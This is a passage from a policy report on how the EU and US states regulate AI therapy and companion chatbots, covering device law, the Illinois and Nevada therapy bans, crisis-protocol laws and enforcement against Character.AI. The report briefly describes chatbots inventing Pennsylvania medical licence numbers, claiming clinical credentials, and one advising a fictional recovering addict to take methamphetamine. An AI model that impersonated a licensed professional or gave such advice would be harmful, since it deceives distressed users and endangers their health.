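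Groups that represent patients don't oppose simplification in general, but they fear safety will suffer. In *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026), the International Diabetes Federation (IDF) insists that patient safety "must remain at its core". The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body that includes employers, unions and civil society groups, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. After the health committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. Its warning also suggests the May deal did not end the argument about devices and the AI Act.

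Critics of the reform can point out that the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It said that there were no viable alternatives to its measures and that it needed to act quickly. It estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year. Of the 427 valid responses to its call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations, 36 from non-governmental organisations and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission has studied the cost of the current rules to companies much more closely than the possible harm to patients from looser ones, though this does not show that the measures are unsafe.

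Both sides mostly argue about products that are already devices. For mental health, the larger problem may be the gap between the rules for those products and the rules for well-being apps, which don't need a notified body's review and usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Moving devices to Section B would narrow that gap, but only by removing duties from companies that had agreed to have their products checked.

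### Deprexis under both laws

Germany gives companies a strong reason to accept the stricter rules, because its public health insurers pay for approved apps. These apps are known as DiGA (digital health applications), and doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps the list of approved apps and normally decides on an application within three months. An app must be a certified medical device in class I, IIa or IIb, and its maker must show that it improves patients' health or care. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the institute can list the app provisionally, usually for a year, while the maker finishes a study.

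GAIA has eight apps in the scheme, including Deprexis, the online depression programme that failed NHS England's review. Users read short passages based on CBT and choose from written replies, and the programme selects what to show them next.

Deprexis is a medical device because GAIA intends it to treat depression, so recital 19 doesn't exempt it. The coordination group reads Rule 11 as putting software like this in class IIa or higher. But during the MDR's transition, some apps that their makers self-certified under the older directive can stay on sale until the end of 2028. A place on the German list therefore doesn't prove that a notified body has examined an app.

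It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to Deprexis. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple scripted programme would be excluded. It can cover expert systems that draw inferences from knowledge their makers have encoded, and a programme that adapts to its users may be a borderline case. If Deprexis is not an AI system, GAIA has no duties under the Act. If it is, a class IIa version would be high-risk, and the duties would apply from August 2028 at the earliest.

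If GAIA replaced the written replies with a language model, the new version would certainly be an AI system, and a notified body would have to examine the change. GAIA would need to tell users that they were talking to AI and, from August 2028, meet the high-risk requirements. The model's supplier would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the chatbot also assessed users' depression and adjusted their treatment, a notified body might put it in class III under Rule 22, which would exclude it from the DiGA scheme.

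GAIA could avoid nearly all of this by selling the same chatbot as a well-being app, but German insurers would then not pay for it as a DiGA. Reimbursement gives companies a commercial reason to acknowledge that their product is a treatment, as Medicare's new codes do in the United States. This incentive is much weaker for companies that already make their money from subscriptions.

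## Illinois and Nevada: keeping therapy for licensed people

US states decide who may practise a profession, and some now use that power to restrict AI therapy. Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that reserve therapy for licensed people, so a chatbot cannot qualify however good its results are. A device regulator, by contrast, assesses whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims, so a company can win permission with a good trial.

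### What Illinois prohibits

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect in August 2025. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this broader than most definitions of a medical purpose, because a service can improve the mental health of people who aren't ill.

Illinois bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, psychiatric nurses and music therapists, but not physicians. Read literally, the Act would stop a psychiatrist from offering psychotherapy. Legislators presumably meant the state's separate medical licensing law to govern doctors.

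The Act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from people who have experienced mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot playing one of these roles would not qualify for either exemption.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists, enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify whether each user, each conversation or each day on sale counts as a violation, which could greatly change the total penalty for an app with thousands of users in the state.

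### What an Illinois therapist may do with AI

A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. The therapist may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes preparing notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding services to refer clients to. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the software produces.

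If a therapist in Illinois records or transcribes sessions and uses AI for supplementary support, the client must first receive a written explanation of what the AI is for and consent in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. AI scribes are therefore legal, but a clinic can't hide the consent request in a long intake form.

Illinois therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. An Illinois therapist therefore could not do what NHS clinicians did and give clients Limbic Care to use between sessions.

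AI also may not "detect emotions or mental states", and the Act makes no exception for results that a therapist checks. That probably rules out software that screens a client's voice for depression, and perhaps software that scans messages for suicidal intent and alerts the therapist. Banning such alerts seems perverse, since they would involve the licensed therapist sooner.

### Nevada's version

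Nevada acted slightly earlier. Its governor signed AB 406 on 5 June 2025, and the law took effect on 1 July, according to Wilson Sonsini's law firm summary, *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) covers care for "mental illnesses or emotional or behavioral disorders", a narrower scope than the Illinois Act's.

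In Nevada, a company may not state or imply, or knowingly program its AI to state or imply, that the AI can provide professional mental health care. It also may not call the AI a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or offer AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can sue for up to $15,000 per violation.

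Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff can use it for administrative tasks under a policy that the state's education department must write. The policy must include a way to examine how accurate and effective the AI is. The department sent schools a memo on these rules in April 2026 (Nevada Department of Education's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (2026)).

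Nevada restricts clinicians more than Illinois does, and its rules cover psychiatrists. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative support, and they must check any session notes or records it produces. Licensing boards can discipline those who break the rules.

| Use of AI by a therapist | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notes from a recorded session | Allowed with the client's written consent | Probably allowed if the therapist checks them |
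| A draft treatment plan | Allowed if the therapist approves it | Probably banned |
| Therapeutic conversation between sessions | Banned | Banned |

### Licensing the therapist, not the product

In most of medicine, the FDA reviews devices and states license the practitioners who use them. An AI therapist that works without a clinician acts as both device and practitioner, so the FDA and a state can reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

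A licence shows that a therapist has met the state's training requirements, and it lets a licensing board discipline them if they harm someone. It doesn't show that their patients get better. No board can discipline a chatbot, which is a fair reason to treat it differently from a person. But the state can fine the company behind the chatbot, and a regulator can require the company to test it on hundreds of patients, which no state requires of a therapist.

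#### A chatbot that never mentions therapy

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps people unwind by talking through their worries. In Illinois, the company could argue that the chatbot is self-help material. Meditation guides such as Calm remain legal there, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). But a personal conversation is less like "material" than a recorded meditation, and the company clearly intends the chatbot to improve people's mental health. The regulator could reasonably decide either way.

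At least one company relied on the wording. Newsday reported that Earkick changed its website's description of its chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". The app stayed available in Illinois.

New wording might not be enough in Nevada, because the "specifically programmed" test depends on what the company built. Instructions telling the chatbot to deliver CBT would be evidence against the company. Nevada's exception for self-help products would not help much, since it covers only advertising and other statements about those products. The company's best defence would be to argue that everyday worry is not a disorder.

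#### A general-purpose assistant and a panic attack

Suppose someone in Las Vegas asks ChatGPT how to get through a panic attack, and it guides them through slow breathing. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for many tasks, so the company probably hasn't "specifically programmed" it to provide mental health care. That could change if OpenAI added a mode for treating anxiety. ChatGPT describing itself as the user's therapist could also create a legal problem, but only if OpenAI had knowingly caused it to do so.

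The Illinois Act has no such test. Helping someone through a panic attack could count as a service to improve their mental health, and the exception for self-help materials is an awkward fit for a general assistant. The company would do better to argue that it offers a general service, not therapy. The regulator would probably accept this, because otherwise it would have to treat almost every chatbot in the state as an unlicensed therapist.

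If so, the Act restricts the specialised product but not the one more people use. Fortune reported that Slingshot made this complaint when it blocked Ash there, telling users that the law had left free the "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate". Users break no law in either state by asking a chatbot for therapy.

#### An FDA-authorised AI therapist in Chicago

The FDA has not yet authorised an AI therapist. If it did, the product could still violate the Illinois Act, which has no exemption for FDA-authorised products. Whoever prescribed it for depression, the company would be at risk because it would be offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts. A psychiatric nurse who prescribed it would also break the rule against letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. A psychiatrist would not, because the Act's limits on therapists don't apply to physicians.

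The ban on offering therapy isn't limited to AI, so it might also apply to treatment apps with scripted lessons, such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx. Their makers could argue that the FDA cleared these apps only to supplement a clinician's care.

Federal law might preempt, or override, the state's ban. Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. Under the FDA's regulations, this applies only where the agency has set specific requirements for that device.

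Whether the FDA has set requirements specific to a device depends largely on the device's route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued under Florida law after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had given the pacemaker 510(k) clearance by comparing it with an older device, without setting safety requirements specific to it. The Supreme Court let her case continue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the FDA had assessed the safety of a balloon catheter itself and granted it premarket approval, and the company could not make significant changes without permission. The Court treated those conditions as specific federal requirements and blocked the patient's claims.

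An AI therapist would probably need a De Novo decision, which falls between premarket approval and 510(k) clearance. Any special controls the FDA attached would look like specific federal requirements but would be less detailed than the conditions of a premarket approval. Later 510(k) products of the same type would have to meet the same controls, so *Lohr* might not govern their cases either.

Illinois would have a good reply in the FDA's regulations, under which section 521 does not displace state licensing of health professions, including those that use devices. The state would argue that its Act is a licensing law. The company would answer that a law keeping its software off the market regulates the device, whatever the legislature calls it.

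The company could also argue that a state ban defeats the purpose of federal review. Courts have reached different results on similar arguments about drugs. In 2014, a federal judge blocked a Massachusetts ban on Zohydro, an opioid the FDA had approved, but in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld West Virginia's restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. Illinois could probably defend its limits on therapists more easily than its ban on companies, because those limits are much closer to ordinary licensing.

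### The states that followed in 2026

Five more states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Three of them allow products that federal agencies have authorised, which largely avoids the preemption problem.

| State | Enacted | What companies may not do | An FDA-authorised AI treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
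| Tennessee | 1 April | Present AI as a qualified mental health professional | Legal if its maker avoids that claim |
| Maine | 13 April | Offer therapy without a licensed professional | Probably exempt |
| Colorado | 3 June | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a therapist | Exempt only if it does not diagnose or treat disorders |
| Vermont | 17 June | Offer mental health services without a professional | Legal if a professional prescribes or recommends it |
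| Rhode Island | 22 June | Offer therapy without a licensed professional | Exempt |

Maine exempts interventions authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare agency, according to the law firm Orrick. The FDA is part of the health department, so interventions it authorises should qualify.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois text but fixes some of its problems. It drops "improve" from the definition of therapy and doesn't make therapists responsible for a supplier's algorithms. It also lets therapists discuss a client's own use of chatbots and advise on it, which is sensible because a therapist who refused to discuss it would not learn what the chatbot had been telling the client. But the Act sets no fine for a company that offers AI therapy.

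Vermont has stronger enforcement. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a company that breaks the rules also breaks consumer protection law, so the state's attorney general and private parties can sue. The Act requires a professional to review and approve any mental health services that involve AI. If a professional had to approve every reply, an authorised AI therapist could hardly operate, so courts may have to read the Act as requiring approval of the treatment as a whole.

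The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) exempts technology that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if it "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Products usually need authorisation because they treat a disorder, so the exemption would exclude almost every authorised product. It could still help apps for which the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Colorado therapists may let AI communicate therapeutically with clients only while the therapist is taking part in real time.

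*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and these five. The title overstates the laws in Tennessee and Colorado, where companies can still offer AI therapy if they are careful about what they claim. Nebraska has a similar rule on claims (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*). California nearly joined the stricter states with a bill by state senator Steve Padilla that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

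### The push to override state AI laws

President Donald Trump argues that state-by-state regulation of AI holds back innovation, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order against it, Missoula Current reports. In the order, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them, though not those that protect children.

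An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has been reluctant to pass a statute for that purpose. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) reports that there was still no federal statute on AI therapy or mental health chatbots in late October 2026. All five of the 2026 state laws came after Trump's order, which evidently didn't discourage those legislatures.

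### Withdrawals and enforcement

Slingshot had blocked Ash in Illinois by early August 2025, Axios reported, before the state had penalised anyone. There seem to be no public reports of fines under the Act, although the regulator may have settled some complaints privately. A company that blocks its product in a state to avoid the risk of a penalty also doesn't find out whether the regulator would have objected.

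Pennsylvania is not one of the seven states, but it has gone further in court. It sued the companion chatbot company Character.ai in May 2026, after a state task force looked for chatbots posing as licensed professionals, according to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. The news organisation Spotlight PA then tested other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On five sites, including Replika, characters gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. States may not need an AI-specific law to act against such obvious deception.

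### Protection or lost access

Professional groups largely welcomed the Illinois Act. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers called it a win for "public protection and professional integrity" in a statement published by the regulator, IDFPR (2025). Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, said chatbots cannot replace a human therapist, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025).

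In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by the University of Illinois, the law professor said that nobody vets AI therapy tools as states vet therapists, and that one chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to cope. This safety concern is a strong argument for testing chatbots before people rely on them, but a weaker one for a ban that would still apply to chatbots that had passed the tests.

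Therapists also have a financial interest in keeping out competitors. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) reports that one stated aim of the Illinois Act was "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. Therapists' warnings could still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

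According to Fortune, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association has suggested federal measures short of a ban, including limits on marketing and addictive design, a duty to track and report suicidal thoughts, and legal protection for people who report bad practices.

The libertarian Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that AB 406 could "prematurely deny residents access" to safe and effective treatment. Pluribus News reports in *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* that supporters of AI therapy also point to the shortage of human therapists. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned how Illinois's ban would work in practice, according to the Daily Herald.

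For now, Illinois residents are mostly losing access to products that no regulator has found effective. That may still leave some people worse off. The loss will be greater if a chatbot does well in rigorous trials, because neither Illinois nor Nevada can allow it without changing the law. An exemption like Rhode Island's would allow such a chatbot while keeping untested products out.

### The free speech objection

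Therapy consists largely of talk, so the bans may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A state could not forbid someone to publish a book on coping with panic attacks, and a company might argue that the same advice should be protected when a chatbot gives it.

The bans on false claims are the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI therapy, told the Daily Herald that the deceptive marketing of these tools was "very obvious". Nevada goes further by banning any claim that an AI can provide professional mental health care. If a good trial showed that a chatbot could provide such care, the state would be suppressing a true statement, which courts are much less likely to allow.

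It is less clear how courts would treat a ban on the conversations themselves. States can regulate professional conduct even when this restricts some speech, and have long required therapists to be licensed. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a general category with less protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it sided with a Colorado counsellor who argued that the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors restricted what she could say to clients. Illinois can argue that its Act differs from Colorado's ban because it restricts who may offer therapy, not which views a therapist may express.

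A company would also have to show that a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that they did. Even if the replies are not protected, users may have a right to receive information, and the company's instructions to the model could count as expression. These arguments would be most persuasive if Illinois applied its broad definition to ordinary supportive conversation, and least persuasive in defence of a chatbot that invents a licence number.

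## Utah, New York and California: duties for chatbots that offer support

Illinois and Nevada forbid companies from selling AI therapy. Utah, New York and California let companies offer chatbots for emotional support but impose duties on those companies, mostly to tell users they are talking to a machine and to direct suicidal users to help. None of these duties requires a company to show that its chatbot improves users' mental health.

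| Law | In force since | Covers a chatbot if | Notice that it is AI | Crisis protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Its maker says it helps with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person would think so | Before first use, after a week away, and when asked | Only in an optional safety policy |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Its design simulates a lasting relationship | At the start and every three hours | Required |
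| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | It can meet a user's social needs | If a reasonable person would take it for a human | Required, and the company must publish it |

### Utah's reasonable person

Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots before the legislature acted. Its talks with interested parties, and a trial agreement involving a chatbot for students, helped shape HB 452, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

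The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a licensed therapist. The definition applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can.

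The reference to a reasonable person matters most for wellness products. Under the FDA's wellness policy, a company that sells a chatbot for unwinding after work can rely heavily on how it describes the product. In Utah, it must also consider what users would reasonably conclude from the conversations. Disclaimers help because they affect what people believe, but one in the terms of service would probably make little difference if the chatbot regularly coached users through panic attacks.

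The test may also broaden over time. As more people turn to chatbots for help with depression, it becomes more reasonable to believe that a chatbot can help, so the test could eventually cover general-purpose assistants.

Utah's law exempts software that only provides scripted output, such as guided meditations, or only connects people with human therapists. A purely scripted chatbot would therefore be exempt even if its maker promised that it would treat depression.

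Suppliers may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or anything users type, with a few exceptions. One exception lets a supplier pass health information to a contractor the chatbot needs to work, if both follow federal health privacy rules. Start-ups that send each message to another company's language model depend on this exception. Because it mentions only health information, read literally it would let a start-up send the model a user's account of a panic attack but not messages unrelated to health.

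A chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what someone has typed to choose or tailor advertisements, so mentioning insomnia should not prompt an advertisement for sleeping pills. The chatbot may still recommend therapy or a particular therapist. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation.

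#### A defence for companies that file a safety policy

Utah also gives suppliers a defence against charges of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct if they have filed a written safety policy with the state, followed it, and kept records of the models and training data they used.

The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot, how users can report harm, and how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The company must also test the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional. This standard is demanding as written, and hard to apply because good figures on how often human therapy harms people are scarce.

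HB 452 requires the state to provide a way to file a policy, but not to approve it. A weak policy could go unnoticed until a user came to harm and the company had to prove that it met the requirements. The defence also would not protect a company against a user's negligence claim or against fines for breaking the disclosure and data rules.

HB 452 requires a crisis plan only as part of this optional policy. A Utah company that files no policy must tell users that its chatbot is a machine, but it doesn't have to do anything when a user writes about suicide. That seems a serious omission in a law about mental health chatbots. The New York and California laws on companion chatbots handle this better, though they don't mention therapy.

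### Companion laws that reach therapy chatbots

According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), New York's law covers AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking about emotions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Many therapy chatbots could fit this description, since a good one would remember last week's conversation and ask how the user had been since. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

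In New York, companies that offer AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that penalties can reach $15,000 a day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

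California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. The text of SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) describes a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm analysis, concludes that this probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

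A company may not let its chatbot talk to users in California unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. In New York, an injured user would have to rely on the attorney general or on other law. The right to sue gives California's protocol requirement more force, although a user would still need to show that the violation caused the injury.

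SB 243 also gave extra protection to users the company knew were minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", as quoted in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. He had wanted a tougher bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm, but the governor vetoed it.

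### Stricter rules for children from 2027

In September 2026, California passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's protections for minors with much longer ones. By default, a chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to the next, and children can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

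The timetable appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. The old ones end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones don't begin until 1 July. During the gap, the company's general crisis protocol will still apply to children, but neither the old nor the new break reminders will.

Adam's Law also relies on medical device law. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A wellness label will therefore not be enough for a product that does therapy with teenagers. The FDA does not yet regulate any generative therapy chatbot as a medical device, so the rule will work as a ban for now, though a company can avoid it by getting its product through review.

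New York went further in a second law, signed on 28 October 2026 and also due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including many that the first law leaves out. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Steyer called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

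If the FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression in 15-year-olds, California would allow it to provide treatment within the time limits. New York has no exemption for authorised devices, and three of the features it bans are ordinary parts of therapy. The chatbot could not imply that it had a professional relationship with the patient, ask questions about emotions that went beyond a direct response to what the patient had written, or use what the patient had told it about their mental health in an earlier session. The company might argue that federal device law overrides the ban, but whether that argument would succeed is as uncertain as it is in Illinois.

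New York's memory rule could make chatbots less safe. If a girl wrote on Monday that she had been collecting pills, the chatbot apparently could not use that on Tuesday when she wrote that she was tired of everything. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety from its limit on memory. New York's attorney general can write rules under the law and could sensibly start with a similar exception.

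Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". That uncertainty and the penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may lead companies to exclude teenagers altogether.

Age checks also affect adults in both states. A California company must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child, and a New York company must use an approved method to check age before it offers adults the features banned for children. Some people confide in chatbots because they can do so anonymously, and they may not want to prove their age first. New York partly addresses this by requiring companies to offer a method that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

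### Similar laws in other states

Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* lists eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Most of the laws impose duties on companies concerning disclosure, safety and minors. The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Those in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

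Washington's law defines companion chatbots much as California's does, but requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols for recognising eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon requires companies to stop their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* notes that both states struggled to separate companion chatbots from customer service ones. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the two laws as a second generation that regulates how chatbots keep people engaged. Colorado's law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

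A company operating nationally could follow the strictest rule on each point, such as hourly reminders for every minor. Rules about what a chatbot may remember or ask would be harder to handle this way, because they change the product itself.

### Character.AI's psychologists

Character.AI lets users create and share characters, and some popular ones have been "psychologists" and "therapists". A user who opens one may see a small notice that it isn't a real person, and then see the character claim years of clinical training.

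In early 2025, the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In June, the Consumer Federation of America and more than twenty other groups sent a complaint to the FTC and to state attorneys general and licensing boards. The groups accused Character.AI and Meta of enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine through characters that claimed to be licensed. They also objected that characters promised confidentiality even though the terms allowed the companies to use what people typed.

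Character.AI's defence is that its characters are fiction and that it tells users so, with an extra warning on characters whose names include words like "psychologist" or "doctor". It can also argue that its users write the characters. That argument is weaker for a false licence number, because the company's model, not the user who created the character, probably made up the number during the conversation.

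In August 2025, Texas's attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI is a more direct test of whether such characters are legal. In November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. This protects teenagers who give their real age or are identified by the company's checks, but not adults who believe a character's claimed credentials.

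In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The orders are part of a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A penalty would require a separate case. An earlier 6(b) study of social media and video streaming companies took nearly four years to produce a report, and chatbots are likely to change a great deal in that time.

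California dealt with false credentials more directly in AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already restricted titles that imply a health licence, and AB 489 makes those restrictions enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans wording in advertising or chatbot output that suggests a licensed person is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the state's health licensing boards can act on it. A "psychologist" character that invented a licence number would clearly violate AB 489, but a character called "Caring Listener" that provided the same therapy would probably be legal under it.

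### Claims, beliefs and behaviour

Laws that depend on a company's claims, such as AB 489, are the easiest to enforce because a screenshot may be enough evidence, but companies can easily avoid them by changing a few words. These laws stop clear wrongs, such as a chatbot giving a false licence number, but do little about the quality of what the chatbot says.

Utah's reasonable-person test is harder to avoid. It suits the psychologist characters on Character.AI, because the state could look at the whole impression a chatbot gives and not just its disclaimer. But companies can't be sure in advance whether the law covers them. User surveys could help settle this, though people differ a good deal in what they think chatbots can do.

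The companion laws apply to chatbots based on their design or capability, so they can cover one whose maker has never mentioned mental health. This seems the best approach for crisis protocols, because a suicidal user is in the same danger whether the product is presented as a therapist, a friend or a study aid. But design or capability is a poor basis for deciding who must prove that a treatment works, since it would include many products that nobody relies on for treatment. Utah's test would suit that decision better if the state asked for evidence of benefit as well as safety.

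### Do reminders and referrals work?

Legislators adopted these duties with little direct evidence that they help. Most users of companion and therapy chatbots already know that they are talking to software, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Many will also never see the reminders due every three hours. Even Therabot's users, who averaged a little over six hours of use across the whole trial, would rarely have talked to it for three hours without a break.

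Labels can still affect how people feel about a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Honest labelling may therefore make a chatbot slightly less comforting, but that is acceptable because it avoids deceiving people. The studies compared AI with a supposed human, so they don't show how repeated reminders affect someone who already knows they are talking to AI.

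Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them, so the reminder may not weaken their attachment. It could also make someone isolated and distressed more aware that no person is listening. The argument is plausible, but the harm has not been clearly demonstrated. It is a reason to test different wordings and timings before more states copy the three-hour rule, and perhaps to avoid interrupting someone in crisis.

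The evidence on crisis referrals is better, and it suggests that giving only a phone number is not enough. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, among users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Common reasons for not using them were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Some users also got a short automated exercise that addressed their reasons for not seeking help. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher with the exercise than without it.

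Only 41.3% of participants answered that follow-up, and the trial measured whether people sought help, but not whether they survived or recovered. Even so, it suggests an easy improvement, which is to try to persuade users to follow a referral. California and New York require only the referral, and a language model could respond to someone's particular objection better than Koko's fixed exercise did.

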